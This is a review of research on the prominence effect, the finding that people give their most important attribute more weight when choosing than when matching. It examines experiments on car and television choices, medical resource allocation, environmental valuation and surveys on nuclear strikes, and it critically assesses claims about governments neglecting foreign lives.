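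Researchers can also tell people which attribute is important. Evangelidis told some people that experts recommend treating ride quality as the most important attribute of a car. This reduced the share choosing the more economical of two cars from 91% to 72%, so most people still seem to have followed their own view. In *Expressing Preferences in a Principal-Agent Task*, Huber, Ariely and Fischer (2002) had people choose, rate and match on behalf of someone else whose preferences they knew, so the researchers knew the correct weights without having to infer them.

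Selart, Boe and Gärling (1999), in *Reasoning About Outcome Probabilities and Values in Preference Reversals*, used matching answers to check that effectiveness was more important than pain relief in medical treatments. If 10 points of effectiveness make up for 15 points of pain relief, effectiveness has 1.5 times the weight. This ratio is meaningful when both scales run from 0 to 100, but with deaths and dollars it would depend on the units. The average ratio was above 1 whichever value participants had to fill in, but it ranged from 1.35 to 3.47, so it is a poor measure of how much more effectiveness mattered.

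All these methods are better than inferring prominence from the choices it is supposed to explain. If researchers infer it that way, no result could count against the effect, as with Erlandsson and colleagues' definition. The inference can also be wrong, because people sometimes stop choosing by an attribute that they still consider important.

### Clearly better, clearly worse and middle options

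Evangelidis and Jonathan Levav showed this experimentally in *Prominence versus dominance* (2013). One television cost $600 and scored 90 for picture quality, and another cost $450 and scored 70. Some people saw only these two. Others also saw one at $450 with a score of 90, the best of the four, and one at $600 with a score of 70, the worst. The extra televisions shouldn't affect which of the original two a person prefers.

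| Pair | Favoured the option better on the prominent attribute: pair alone | With added options | Favoured the other option: pair alone | With added options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Televisions | 69% | 47% | 20% | 30% |
| Apartments | 66% | 42% | 17% | 24% |
| Cars | 82% | 69% | 18% | 22% |
| Disasters to support | 75% | 58% | 19% | 30% |

The car experiment described the clearly better car as discontinued, so nobody could choose it. The disaster experiment added only a clearly worse option. The prominent attribute lost influence each time, but in the first three experiments the other option gained less than half of the support lost by the option that the prominent attribute favoured. Many people rated the two televisions or apartments equally, and 8% chose no car.

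Evangelidis suggests that people first look for an option that is better or worse in every respect, and then keep applying this test to two options even though neither is better in every respect. In line with this, the prominent attribute lost less influence when participants answered questions about the original two cars before the added ones.

People's choices are a poor guide to what they consider important. When 176 people rated the importance of fuel efficiency and ride quality on a ten-point scale, the ratings differed by about 2 points whether people saw two cars or four. This gap explained 53% of the variation in preferences between the original two cars when people saw only those two, but 12% when they saw all four. Someone who looked only at the preferences might have concluded that fuel efficiency had become less important.

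A middle option can also draw people away from the prominent attribute. In another of Evangelidis's experiments, 81% of people chose a car that did 33 miles per gallon and scored 73 for ride quality over one that did 24 miles per gallon and scored 83. Adding a third car that did 15 miles per gallon and scored 93 made the 24 mpg car the middle option, and its share rose from 19% to 45%. If preferences were stable, adding an option should not make an existing one more popular.

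When the added car instead did 42 miles per gallon and scored 63 for ride quality, only 29% chose it, although it was the best on the prominent attribute. A simpler explanation for this result is that people may reasonably have thought the extra fuel economy wasn't worth another 10 points of ride quality. Going from 24 to 33 miles per gallon saves about 1.1 gallons over 100 miles, while going from 33 to 42 saves about two thirds of a gallon.

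Adding options made people rely less on the prominent attribute, but they still relied on it when they expected to lose something on it. When people considered two restaurants, 87% favoured the one with the higher rating. Adding two more restaurants, clearly better and worse than the original two, cut that share to 69%. Other people first read that their usual restaurant, now closed, had a rating of 10, higher than any of the alternatives. Of these people, 85% favoured the higher-rated of the original two when there were only two restaurants, and 91% did when there were four.

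These experiments show that people rely less on the prominent attribute in some larger sets. None of them included matching, so they don't show whether the gap between choice and matching closes.

### Figures that people don't trust

People may also neglect an important attribute if they doubt the figures for it. Evangelidis and Bram Van den Bergh analysed private donations after 381 natural disasters between 2000 and 2011. Each additional death was associated with more than $9,000 in extra donations, but the number of survivors who needed help made no detectable difference. Yet when 58 people compared a disaster that killed 8,000 and affected 4,000 with one that killed 4,000 and affected 8,000, 78% said the second should get more money.

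Evangelidis's explanation is that people consider the number affected more relevant than the number of deaths, but less reliable. In one test, 244 students said how much money tornado victims should get. Raising the number of "affected" people from 2,000 to 4,000 did not significantly increase the average, which went from €1.02 million to €1.20 million. When the text described the same numbers of people as "homeless", which others had rated as a more reliable figure, the average rose from €0.92 million to €1.65 million. The difference between the two increases narrowly missed statistical significance, and "homeless" also gives a clearer picture of what people need, which could explain the larger increase.

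Having to compare disasters may matter as much as reliability. In an experiment with 345 people, those who had just compared two disasters then judged a single one by the number of people affected and not by the number of deaths. Those who had made no comparison did the opposite. Facing a conflict between attributes seems to make people ask which matters more, although the difference between the groups in the influence of the number affected was not itself statistically significant.

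### Adding a chance of success

A new attribute can take over some of the influence of the previously prominent one. Selart and colleagues had 32 students match medical treatments and also rate single treatments from 0 to 100. For the ratings, half the students learned that a treatment would work as described in only 25% of cases. The table shows the average weight of effectiveness divided by that of pain relief.

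| Group | Matching | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| No probability mentioned | 1.85 | 4.25 |
| 25% chance of success in the rating task | 1.52 | 2.32 |

If we calculate θ for ratings instead of choices, it is about 0.44 without the probability and 0.66 with it. The prominence effect of effectiveness was therefore weaker but still present when students also had to think about the chance of success.

The evidence is weak, because the groups did not differ significantly in how much the ratio rose. The analysis also left out five students whose ratings gave pain relief zero or negative weight, four of them in the group without probabilities. If these students were judging by effectiveness alone, leaving them out hid some of the difference between the groups.

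In a second experiment, 32 other students considered treatments that differed in their chance of success and in either effectiveness or pain relief. The matching answers showed that the chance of success was the more important attribute, and both choices and ratings showed a prominence effect in its favour. Effectiveness can therefore be the prominent attribute when compared with pain relief but not when compared with the chance of success.

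### Zeros and explicit attributes

An attribute may also gain influence because one of its values is zero. *Much Ado About Nothing* (Zhang and Slovic, 2017) found that people strongly prefer options that might result in no deaths, even when the expected number of deaths is relatively high. Suppose one plan would certainly lead to 100 deaths, while another has an even chance of 300 deaths or none. The second plan has 150 expected deaths, but only it might save everyone.

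Zhang and Slovic suggest that this is a prominence effect, because an option that might result in no deaths is easy to defend. However, the effect appeared only when they described outcomes as deaths, not as lives saved. "Everyone may be saved" seems just as easy to defend as "no one may die", so ease of justification is unlikely to be the full explanation, and the zero itself may attract attention.

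Saving a high proportion of a group can be attractive even when it means saving fewer lives. *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* describes an earlier finding that people prefer saving 225 people out of 300 to saving 230 out of 920.

Arad and Maltz (2018), in *Turning-on Dimensional Prominence in Decision Making*, offer a more general account. They call an attribute "turned on" in an option when the option's description makes the attribute's attractive side explicit. A desirable attribute, such as interest on savings, is turned on when its value is above zero, and an undesirable one, such as inequality, when its value is exactly zero. An attribute gets more weight when it is turned on in more options.

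In one experiment, 201 people imagined putting a bonus in a current account, a savings plan that paid 4% a year or a risky stock. As a simplified illustration of the model, suppose that ready access to money is turned on only in the account, safe gains only in the plan and high returns only in the stock. Each attribute then gets a third of the weight. If the account starts to pay interest, safe gains are turned on in two options and get half the weight, while the other two attributes get a quarter each.

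The share of people who chose the account fell from 23% when it paid no interest to 11% when it paid 2%, while the savings plan gained 15 points. The share who mentioned safe gains when explaining their choice rose from 33% to 49%. But an account that pays 2% may also look like a poor version of a plan that pays 4%, in which case the result resembles the attraction effect.

Rewording an option can be enough to change what people compare. In another experiment, 60% of students chose a lottery that offered 60 shekels "with certainty" and a 14% chance of 35 more. When the text described it as an 86% chance of 60 shekels and a 14% chance of 95, its share fell to 42%. Most of that lost share went to a lottery with an even chance of 40 or 95 shekels. When that lottery was not available, the new wording made the first one more popular. This is good evidence that the wording changed what students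 compared, and not just how attractive the first lottery seemed.

The model can't explain the traffic-safety problem, in which both programs leave some deaths and cost some money, so neither attribute is zero. But it implies that a program with no deaths would draw extra attention to deaths.

### Price, quality and bad features

Shoppers probably trade off price and quality more often than any other pair of attributes. Carmon and Simonson (1998) examined how people make this trade-off in choice and matching. Which attribute is prominent depends on the product. Evangelidis treated quality as prominent for cameras and price as prominent for editions of a film on disc. Given two options, 95% of participants chose the better camera and 70% chose the cheaper edition.

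Willemsen and Keren (2002), in *Negative-based prominence*, found that people are also more sensitive to negative features in choice than in matching. This could strengthen or weaken the prominent attribute's influence. Joan would have another reason to take the interesting job if the duller one were unbearably dull, but she would have a reason to reject the interesting job if it paid too little to live on.

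In three experiments reported in *The role of negative features in joint and separate evaluation*, Willemsen and Keren (2004) found that negative attributes weigh more when people rate options separately than when they rate them together. An option that is excellent on the prominent attribute but poor on another may therefore be rated lower when judged separately, even if prominence plays no part.

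### More than two attributes

When each of two options is better on one of two attributes, counting wins can't settle the choice, but with more attributes it can. Suppose Joan's interesting job is better only on interest, while the duller one has higher pay, a shorter journey, longer holidays and a better pension. If she goes by the most important attribute, interest, she takes the interesting job, but if she counts, the duller job wins by four to one. "It is better in four ways out of five" is also an easy reason to give.

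Counting gives every attribute the same weight. If people count when they choose but weigh the attributes carefully when they match, the prominent attribute could get less weight in choice than in matching, the reverse of the usual effect. The result would also depend on how the attributes are listed. Splitting pay into basic salary, bonus and overtime could give the duller job two more wins without changing either job.

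Even with seven attributes to consider, patients in the study of glucose monitors gave some far more weight than others when choosing. A long list of attributes therefore doesn't rule out a strong prominence effect, but we can't assume one either.

Response times might help show how prominence affects a choice. Zhao and Bhatia (2018), in *Prominence in Multi-Attribute Choice*, study choices between two options with drift diffusion models, in which a person gathers evidence until there is enough to choose one. In such a model, a prominent attribute could give an option a head start or add evidence for it throughout. A head start would matter most in quick decisions, because in slow ones evidence from the other attributes would have more time to outweigh it.

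### When to expect a strong effect

The traffic-safety problem has most of the features that should make the effect strong. There are only two programs, they differ on two attributes, and neither is better on both. Most people would probably put lives first, and they have no obvious reason to doubt the figures. Choice is also compared with matching, which Fischer and Hawkins found favours the more important attribute less than ratings do. These features may explain why the problem had the lowest θ of the six, although this is an after-the-fact explanation.

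A better test would change one of these features, for example by adding a third program that reduced deaths only to 590 a year and cost $3 million. Program Y would then be the middle option, and Evangelidis's results suggest that fewer people would choose Program X. If matching answers for X and Y stayed the same, the gap between choice and matching would shrink, even though people cared about lives as much as before.

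## How strong is the effect in decisions about health, lives and the environment?

Medical decisions can resemble the traffic-safety problem, with two options that trade health against money. Persson and colleagues studied such decisions in 1,217 Swedish adults and a smaller group of experts in health-care priority setting, or deciding what a health service should pay for first. Most of the experts had worked on priority setting as researchers, policy makers or clinicians.

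### A safe treatment at a price people set themselves

Participants imagined that their job was to allocate resources between treatments. In one scenario, about 1,000 adults with cancer could expect to live one year without treatment and 10 to 15 years with it. One treatment killed 1% of patients immediately and, in the experts' version, cost $100,000 per patient. The other killed nobody, and participants filled in the cost that would make the two equally attractive. In the second scenario, about 300 patients were bedridden with a herniated spinal disc. One treatment cost $30,000 and left 2% of patients paralysed from the waist down. The other paralysed nobody, and participants again filled in the matching cost.

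Small differences in the cost per patient add up to large sums. Suppose an expert writes $150,000 for the safe cancer treatment. Treating 1,000 patients would then cost $50 million more and prevent 10 deaths, so her answer implies that preventing a death is worth $5 million. If she writes $105,000, the implied value is $500,000.

After some unrelated questions, participants saw the same treatments with their own figures filled in and chose which to fund. The instructions suggested tossing a coin if both were equally attractive. Most chose the safe treatment.

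| Scenario | Swedish public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 90% of 660 | 81% of 107 |
| Herniated disc | 94% of 844 | 86% of 113 |

Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect. Among the experts who had worked on priority setting, 82% and 87% chose the safe treatment. Experts overall chose it about 9 percentage points less often than the public, but they also answered in a different language and currency, so expertise may not be the reason for the difference.

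### How good were the matches?

Persson and colleagues excluded anyone who priced the safe treatment no higher than the risky one. This removed 46% of the Swedish sample in the cancer scenario and 31% in the other. The rule is very unlikely to have inflated the result. Someone who wrote a lower figure would later have seen a treatment that was both safer and cheaper, so choosing it would not have been evidence of a prominence effect. The researchers also set the rule before they collected any data.

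The exclusions still cast doubt on the quality of the matching answers. Persson and colleagues think most of the excluded answers were protest bids from people who object to putting a price on health. Others may have misunderstood the task. If almost half of the sample would not or could not give a usable figure, some of the rest probably gave theirs with little thought.

The paper's supplement contains some evidence of this. In it, Persson and colleagues divide participants into four groups by the cost they had written down.

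| Cost written for the safe treatment | Public, cancer | Public, disc | Experts, cancer | Experts, disc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 96% | 96% | 96% | 83% |
| Second quarter | 93% | 97% | 85% | 92% |
| Third quarter | 90% | 93% | 81% | 88% |
| Highest quarter | 79% | 90% | 62% | 78% |

If every match were exact, the amount a person wrote shouldn't affect her choice, because she would find the two treatments equally good. But if people make random mistakes, those who write very low figures will often have gone too low, and those who write very high figures too high. When people who went too low see the safe treatment again, it is a bargain. The cancer results fit this pattern, so some people in the lowest quarter probably chose the safe treatment because it was good value, not because of the prominence effect.

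Random mistakes can't explain the whole result, though. In the highest quarter, where overpricing should be most common, 79% and 90% of the public still chose the safe treatment. The evidence from experts is weaker, because only 16 of the 26 in the highest quarter chose the safe cancer treatment, which is not significantly different from an even split.

A consistent bias would be harder to rule out. If people started from the $100,000 they were shown and adjusted too little, most of their figures would be too low, and the safe treatment would be a bargain for nearly everyone. Persson and colleagues consider this unlikely because Slovic had already ruled out biased matching as the cause of such results and because the experts were used to both tasks. The first reason depends heavily on Slovic's small experiment with typists, which required no matching. The experts also showed a smaller effect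 than the public, which weakens the second reason.

Persson and colleagues predict that people would pay substantially more for safety before switching, but choices at the indifference point can't show this. Another limit is that the safe treatment carried no risk in either scenario. They chose this design because debates about patient safety often focus on eliminating risk, and because it made the prominent attribute easy to identify in advance. They accept that the effect might be weaker in a choice between risks of 1% and 2%, as the attraction of zero deaths would also suggest.

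### Money that could treat someone else

Persson and colleagues use their result to explain why health services neglect opportunity costs. The opportunity cost of a treatment is what the same money would have achieved elsewhere. If the safe cancer treatment costs an extra $50 million and prevents 10 deaths, and another program could prevent 50 for the same sum, choosing the safe treatment leads to 40 more deaths than funding the other program.

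In a health service with a fixed budget, spending more on some patients leaves less for the health of others. But the decision maker sees only a risk to identifiable patients and a sum of money. Persson and colleagues expect people to resist moving money to where it does more good, even if they find the policy reasonable in principle. They expect the problem to be worse for politicians, who have to justify their decisions to a public that hears about the treatments they fund but rarely about the ones they don't.

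The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The scenarios mentioned no other use for the money, and the general instructions told participants to consider only the information given, so someone who ignored other patients was following instructions. The experiment suggests that cost has less influence in choice than in matching, but it doesn't show whether people would still choose the safe treatment if they knew who would go without care as a result.

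Baron and Ubel (2001), in *Revising a Priority List Based on Cost-Effectiveness*, studied a decision in which several treatments compete for money. A cost-effectiveness list ranks treatments by benefit per dollar. Suppose one treatment has a benefit of 80 points and costs $40,000, and another has a benefit of 30 points and costs $10,000. The cheaper one ranks higher because it produces 3 points per $1,000, compared with 2 for the other.

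In three online experiments, Baron and Ubel asked people to judge the value of 16 health benefits. Some people used a rating scale. Others made person trade-offs, a kind of matching in which they said how many people would have to receive one benefit to match the value of another benefit given to a set number of people. Each person then saw a priority list based on their own judgments and was asked whether anything should move up or down. In every experiment, people wanted to move up treatments with large benefits, even when these cost more.

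This adds to Persson and colleagues' result because it doesn't depend on anyone naming a price for safety. But prominence is only part of the explanation. People wanted fewer changes to the list if, before judging each benefit, they had said whether it was above or below the midpoint of the scale, a step that earlier research had found to reduce distorted judgments. Some of the changes therefore probably corrected poor ratings. People may also reject ranking treatments by benefit per dollar, in which case wanting to change the list would not be inconsistent. Baron and Ubel conclude that people should be wary of adjusting a priority list by looking at the list itself.

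### Which patients to help

Erlandsson and colleagues asked participants to compare projects that cost the same but helped different kinds of patients, such as children or adults. Participants first matched two projects, usually by filling in a number of patients, and later chose between them. The researchers expected the kind of patient to be the prominent attribute and the number of lives saved to be the secondary one.

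In the Swedish study, 940 people gave usable matching answers and 150 of them made the choices at least a month later. In the American study, 435 people did both tasks in one session. People in both studies were encouraged to choose at random if they found the projects equally attractive.

Overall, between 67% and 90% of the Swedish choices favoured the project the researchers expected. But these totals include people whose matching answers had made that project better in both respects. For example, someone who wrote that 75 adults were as good as 100 children later chose between those two projects. That person could choose the children because there were more of them, without giving extra weight to their age.

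Such answers are probably often mistakes. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that a person might think an adult matters 75% as much as a child and so write 75, although this view implies 133. All 25 Swedes who had apparently valued adults more than children later chose the children, which fits this explanation.

The table therefore shows the strictest test, which covers only people who had valued the expected group more highly. They had to choose between helping that group and saving more people.

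| Project expected to be favoured | Valued both groups equally in matching: Sweden | US | Chose the expected project although it saved fewer: Sweden | US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children, not adults | 31% | 57% | 73% | 83% |
| Women, not men | 88% | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| Patients with healthier habits, not smokers and drinkers | 30% | 46% | 69% | 73% |
| Own country, not another | 76% | 81% | 76% | 73% |
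| Patients now, not in the future | 19% | 15% | 74% | 82% |
| No side effects, not a small risk of a deadly one | 17% | 26% | 59% | 59% |
| Patients sure to die if untreated, not those with a 30% chance | 17% | 15% | 66% | 37% |
| Patients whose disease the participant partly caused | 47% | Not tested | 39% | Not tested |

The results are fairly consistent for age, healthy habits, nationality and existing patients. They are weaker for side effects, where the Swedish figure is not significantly above one half. The figures for women come from only 10 and 15 people, because hardly anyone had valued women more highly.

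The effect did not appear in two cases. Participants favoured patients whose disease they had partly caused when the two projects were equally effective, but not when the other project would save more people. Erlandsson and colleagues found this idea hard to convey in a short description and left it out of the American study.

The other exception is the choice between patients who would certainly die without treatment and patients who had some chance of surviving without it. Treatment raised the chance of survival from 0% to 40% in the first group and from 30% to 70% in the second. In matching, most people in both countries valued the second group more, contrary to the researchers' expectations. In choice, 79% of Swedes but only 46% of Americans helped the first group. Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that the project with the lower final chance of survival made a bad impression during matching,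 and that this impression was still fresh when the Americans chose but had faded for the Swedes, who chose a month later. They also suggest that the Americans may have answered faster and less carefully. Both explanations are possible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results.

The order of the projects may also have influenced the Swedish results. When participants in that study chose between two identical projects, 61% picked the one listed first. The American study varied the order, and its participants chose each of the identical projects about equally often. Most of the other results were similar in both studies, so order is unlikely to be the main cause.

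### A negative correlation

People who valued the expected groups more in matching were less likely to choose them later. The correlation was −0.34 in Sweden and −0.20 in the United States. The design produces much of this correlation, so it is weak evidence that matching and choice measured opposing values.

In *Online supplementary material 3 (OSM 3)*, Erlandsson and colleagues point out that people with low matching scores later faced easy choices. Their answers had made the expected project better in both respects, so they chose it, whereas people with high scores had to give up lives to choose it. Even if everyone understood the task perfectly, there would be no reason to expect a positive correlation between matching scores and choices, because each person would be choosing between projects that she had made equal. To find out whether people who value children highly in matching also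 favour them in choice, researchers would have to offer everyone the same projects.

Matching answers can depend heavily on which number people are asked to fill in. One dilemma, which Erlandsson and colleagues dropped from their main analysis, compared patients from a group of 200 people in need with patients from a group of 1,000. When people filled in the number of patients to treat, 51% to 70% valued those from the smaller group more. When they filled in the chance of survival instead, only 15% to 23% did. A single person's match is therefore an unreliable baseline for judging her choices.

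### Women and men

Most participants valued women and men equally in matching, but over 80% of these participants then chose to help the women. Female participants did so more often (97% in Sweden and 91% in the United States), but most male participants did too (67% and 74%).

Erlandsson and colleagues suggest that people want to express views they can defend. In matching, people can say that all lives are equally valuable. A choice doesn't allow this answer, so they pick the project that is easier to justify. But it's also possible that people use "women first" only to break a tie.

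*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested in separate evaluation* (Erlandsson, 2021) reports a later series of ten experiments with 9,187 people, which tested whether people use a preference only to break ties or will save fewer lives to follow it. Some people chose between two medical projects, while others rated each of the same two projects and divided a budget between them. When one project would save six women and the other six men, 78% chose the women, although 63 of the 75 people who divided a budget split it equally. When the choice was between four women and six men, only 31% chose the women. Most people therefore seem to favour women when the numbers are equal, but not when it means saving two fewer lives.

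Other preferences outweighed extra lives. The table shows the share of people who favoured the project named first. It counts half of those who rated the projects equally, or split the budget equally, as favouring each project.

| Projects | Choice | Ratings | Division of a budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 patients now or 6 in a year | 80% | 63% | 65% |
| 1 relative or 3 strangers | 70% | 38% | 53% |
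| 4 children or 6 adults | 60% | 38% | 52% |
| 4 patients with healthy habits or 6 with unhealthy ones | 59% | 39% | 51% |
| 4 Americans or 6 Poles | 47% | 28% | 36% |
| 4 women or 6 men | 31% | 18% | 26% |
| 1 identified child or 3 unidentified ones | 13% | 12% | 12% |
| All 4 patients in need or 6 out of 100 | 46% | 61% | 55% |

These comparisons are better evidence about the size of the effect than choices between matched projects, because everyone in a comparison saw the same options and nobody had to find an indifference point. Across the first six rows, the project named first got an average of 58% of choices, compared with 37% in ratings and 47% in budgets. These gaps of about 21 and 11 percentage points are smaller than the average gap of 38 points between choice and matching in the 1988 experiments.

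Ties could still explain some of the difference, since people who rate two projects equally would have to pick one in a choice. If they all picked the project named first, its average share in the ratings would rise to about 43%, still 15 points below its share of choices. If everyone who split the budget equally also picked that project, its average share of the budget would rise to 59%, and the gap would disappear. So ties can't fully explain the difference between choice and ratings, but they may fully explain the difference between choice and budgets. However, some people who aren't indifferent may split the budget equally because they think it fair to give both groups something.

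The last two rows show that a vivid or appealing attribute doesn't always gain weight in choice. Hardly anyone chose one identified child over three unidentified ones. Saving everyone in a small group was less popular in choice than in ratings, perhaps because the number of lives saved was the prominent attribute in that comparison.

Several of these preferences were absent when people saw only one project. One group gave a project to treat six patients now an average rating of 73 out of 100, and another group gave a project to treat six patients a year from now a 70. When people saw both projects, the ratings were 81 and 58, and when they had to choose, 67 of 68 people chose to treat the patients now. Much of the preference for existing patients seems to come from seeing the two projects side by side.

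### Cleaner air or a better computer

Choice and pricing also give different results when people compare environmental improvements with consumer goods. Economists often value cleaner air or protected wetlands by asking people how much they would pay for them, a method called contingent valuation. Irwin, Slovic and colleagues (1993) compared such prices with choices in *Preference reversals and the measurement of environmental values*. Slovic describes one experiment in which people considered better air quality and a computer upgrade, and 41% of them chose the cleaner air as more valuable but put a higher price on the upgrade.

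Slovic offers two explanations. People have nobler reasons for preferring clean air, which should help it in a choice, as the argument from justification predicts. A better computer has a familiar market price, which should help it when people have to name a sum. The result therefore combines a prominence effect with an effect of answering in money, and we can't tell from the 41% how much each contributes. The beach-pollution problem is less affected by this, because people could fill in an amount of pollution as well as a cost.

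Irwin and colleagues sometimes asked for a choice by asking which improvement people would pay more for, a question about money that doesn't require a figure. Overall, people still favoured air quality more in the choice questions than when they stated prices. When people were asked the same kind of question about O'Donnell's everyday goods, they favoured the useful good, as they did when stating prices. Clean air and useful goods are both easy to defend, so ease of justification alone doesn't predict whether choice or pricing will favour an option.

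People might also put a low price on clean air because it benefits everyone, whereas a computer upgrade benefits only its owner, and they think polluters or taxpayers in general should bear the cost. *Valuing Environmental Resources*, by Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, cites another finding that people put a higher value on reducing the risks from chemical products when they compared pairs of options than when they stated how much they would pay. Reluctance to pay for other people is less likely to explain the low prices here, because someone who uses a safer product gets at least part of the benefit herself.

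## Does the effect explain why governments put national security above foreign lives?

Slovic thought from the start that the effect might influence foreign policy. In 1974, he described a government that must choose between two alliances, one better for trade and the other for national defence. He reasoned that if the government hesitates, it probably finds the two about equally good. If it also considers defence more important than trade, the probability that it will eventually choose the alliance that is better for defence is 0.7 or perhaps 0.8.

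That is about how often Slovic's students chose by the attribute they considered more important. He did not test the prediction on governments, and a test would be hard to design because governments also hesitate when ministers disagree or negotiations take a long time.

Slovic (2015), in *When (In)Action Speaks Louder Than Words*, made a bolder claim about genocide and other mass killings. The argument runs as follows:

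1. Leaders say that they place a high value on preventing mass killing. US President Barack Obama called it a "core moral responsibility" of the United States.
2. Intervention often conflicts with national security, for example because it puts soldiers at risk.
3. Leaders have to justify their decisions, but they don't have to justify general statements of their values in the same way.
4. Security is easier to defend to voters, legislators and allies than the lives of unnamed foreigners.
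5. Leaders therefore choose inaction even when their stated values favour intervention.

Delaney and Slovic add that leaders probably don't realise they are doing this. Security draws their attention away from the lives at stake, so they make a choice they would reject if they weighed both.

### Stated values without a rate of exchange

In the traffic-safety problem, every matching answer implied a value for a life, which the researchers could compare with people's choices. They can't do the same for presidents, who give speeches about moral responsibility but don't say how many foreign lives are worth a soldier's. Suppose 50 soldiers would die in a mission that saved 10,000 foreigners, or 200 for each soldier. A president who refuses the mission contradicts his own values only if he thinks that saving 200 foreigners, or fewer, is worth a soldier's life.

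Leaders' stated priorities often agree with their choices. Slovic (2016), in *Psychological Perspectives on Terrorism, National Security, and Human Rights*, quotes Obama calling the safety of the American people "my most important obligation" and George W. Bush saying much the same in 2009. Slovic and Lin (2018), in *The Caveman and the Bomb in the Digital Age*, recall that in 2013, after some 80,000 people had died in Syria, Obama acknowledged humanitarian interests there but said his "bottom line" was America's security. Slovic treats these remarks as signs of the prominence effect, but they are equally good evidence that both presidents sincerely put security first.

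The psychological research behind the argument has the same weakness. Delaney and Slovic cite a study by Shnabel and colleagues, which found that people seek safety first and only then try to maintain a positive moral image. Slovic also appealed to Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, in which people satisfy needs such as safety before higher ones. But someone with these priorities should put security first in both matching and choice, so there would be no prominence effect.

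Delaney and Slovic also compare opinion polls with government policy on torture. In the polls, 53% of Americans in 2001 and 59% in 2005 were unwilling to have officials torture known terrorists who had details of future attacks. Citizens answered the polls but officials ran the interrogation programs, so the difference may be a disagreement between two groups of people.

### What the historical cases can show

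In Rwanda in 1994, about 800,000 people were murdered in 100 days while other countries watched. In Syria, the United States had detailed information, and some of its officials argued for action. In a dissent document of June 2016, State Department officials called for military force, citing over 400,000 deaths and 12 million people driven from their homes. Ignorance is therefore a poor explanation for inaction in Syria.

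The cases don't show how leaders weighed the options. In his talk, Slovic quotes John Kerry, then secretary of state, explaining why the United States would fight the Islamic State but not Hezbollah, a Lebanese militia allied with the Syrian government: "Hezbollah is not plotting against us." Slovic labels this "Security prominence?" The question mark is appropriate because Kerry also said in the same conversation that Congress would never agree to use force, which suggests a political obstacle.

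*The Prominence Effect*, a page about this research on the Arithmetic of Compassion website, acknowledges that secrecy makes it hard to assess how often presidents neglect the tradeoff between national security and foreign lives. It still treats repeated failures to stop genocide as a sign that the effect plays a role. But the hypothesis is supposed to explain this inaction, and other explanations predict it too.

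A fair test would also have to include cases where governments acted. Wexler's 2015 essay *Valuing Foreign Lives in Genocides & Mass Atrocities*, in the *University of Illinois Law Review*'s online series, mentions Kosovo, Libya and the protection of the Yazidis in Iraq. Researchers would need to establish which option was better for security without looking at what the government did. This is difficult because, as Wexler points out, officials can nearly always argue that continued killing threatens national security. For example, they could argue that Boko Haram's killings might eventually threaten the government of Nigeria, an oil exporter.

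### American soldiers and Iranian civilians

Slovic later extended the argument to nuclear weapons, the subject of the closest experiments. Slovic and Lin suggest that leaders considering a nuclear strike will focus on security and hardly think about the civilians it would kill. They cite a 2017 survey by Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in which almost 60% of Americans prioritized protecting US troops and winning a hypothetical war with Iran, even if this meant deliberately killing millions of civilians.

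*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a larger set of experiments based on the same scenario, with 2,957 American adults. Participants read that the United States would win a ground war against Iran but could end it sooner with a nuclear strike on a city. Different groups read different estimates of how many American soldiers would die in the ground war and how many civilians the strike would kill. They then chose between the ground war and the strike. The table shows how many civilians the strike would kill for each soldier it saved.

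| Soldiers saved by the strike | If it kills 100,000 civilians | If it kills 2 million civilians |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 8,000 | 12.5 | 250 |
| 20,000 | 5 | 100 |
| 40,000 | 2.5 | 50 |

Support for a strike rose with the number of soldiers it would save, but even the larger strike had significant support when it would save only 100. Unless they had other reasons for wanting the strike, these supporters accepted 20,000 civilian deaths for each soldier saved. Some probably did have other reasons, since support was higher among people with punitive attitudes, such as those who favoured the death penalty.

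The rise in support is evidence against the most extreme form of the prominence effect. If everyone had simply chosen the option that protected American soldiers, support would have been as high for saving 100 as for saving 40,000. Many people must have taken the size of the tradeoff into account.

Another comparison suggests a cause other than prominence. One group read that a strike would reduce American deaths from 8,000 to none, and another group read that it would reduce them from 20,000 to 12,000. Both strikes would save 8,000 soldiers, but fewer people supported the second. The researchers had predicted this because people become less sensitive to each additional death as the total grows. A preference for preventing every death could also explain it.

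Later in the survey, participants chose among the ground war and both strikes. According to Scientific American, more people then chose the smaller strike, which would kill 100,000, including many who had previously rejected a strike. This resembles the attraction effect in Simonson's experiments, because the larger strike makes the smaller one look better. The number of soldiers' lives at stake hadn't changed, so the prominence of those lives can't explain the shift.

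None of these comparisons measures a prominence effect, because nobody did a matching task. Participants rated the importance of seven considerations, but only after choosing. A simple test would be to ask another group how many American deaths in the ground war would make it exactly as bad as the strike. Comparing their answers with the choices would show whether the effect occurs, at least among the public.

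In *Does Introspection Increase Humanitarian Concerns in Judgment and Decision Making?*, Slovic, Van Boven and colleagues planned a related test for 2018 to 2020. They proposed to study whether people give others' welfare less weight than they think they should, and whether reflecting on their beliefs narrows the gap. This would compare stated and actual weights in the same people, which isn't possible with the historical cases. The project description contains predictions but no results.

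### Other explanations for inaction

People may fail to respond to mass killing because large numbers don't move them, a tendency Slovic calls psychic numbing. In an experiment described in *Valuing life*, participants said how many lives a medical research institute would have to save to deserve a $10 million grant. The median answer was 9,000 when 15,000 people were at risk, but 100,000 when 290,000 were. Participants gave a number, much as they would in a matching task, so numbing can distort stated values as well as choices.

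Gregory and Slovic, in *Decision Making to Prevent Genocide*, suggest that numbing may explain why the United States responded militarily to images of children hurt by chemical weapons in Syria but not to the years of rising death tolls before them. Prominence explains this less well, unless the attacks also changed the security interests at stake. In his 2016 talk, Slovic argues that numbing can't be the full explanation because well-informed leaders who aren't numb still decline to intervene. He doesn't say how he knows that they aren't numb. In *Valuing life*, he combines the two explanations, suggesting that leaders who feel little about mass deaths focus on more tangible costs.

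Leaders may also doubt that intervention would work. Gregory and Slovic discuss an irrational version of this doubt, in which people give up on helping some victims because they can't help them all. But the doubt can be reasonable. If the mission in which 50 soldiers would die has only a one in four chance of saving the 10,000 foreigners, it saves an average of 50 foreigners for each soldier lost, compared with 200 if success were certain. A president who requires at least 100 would reject the mission at these odds and approve it if it were certain to work, without any change in how he values lives.

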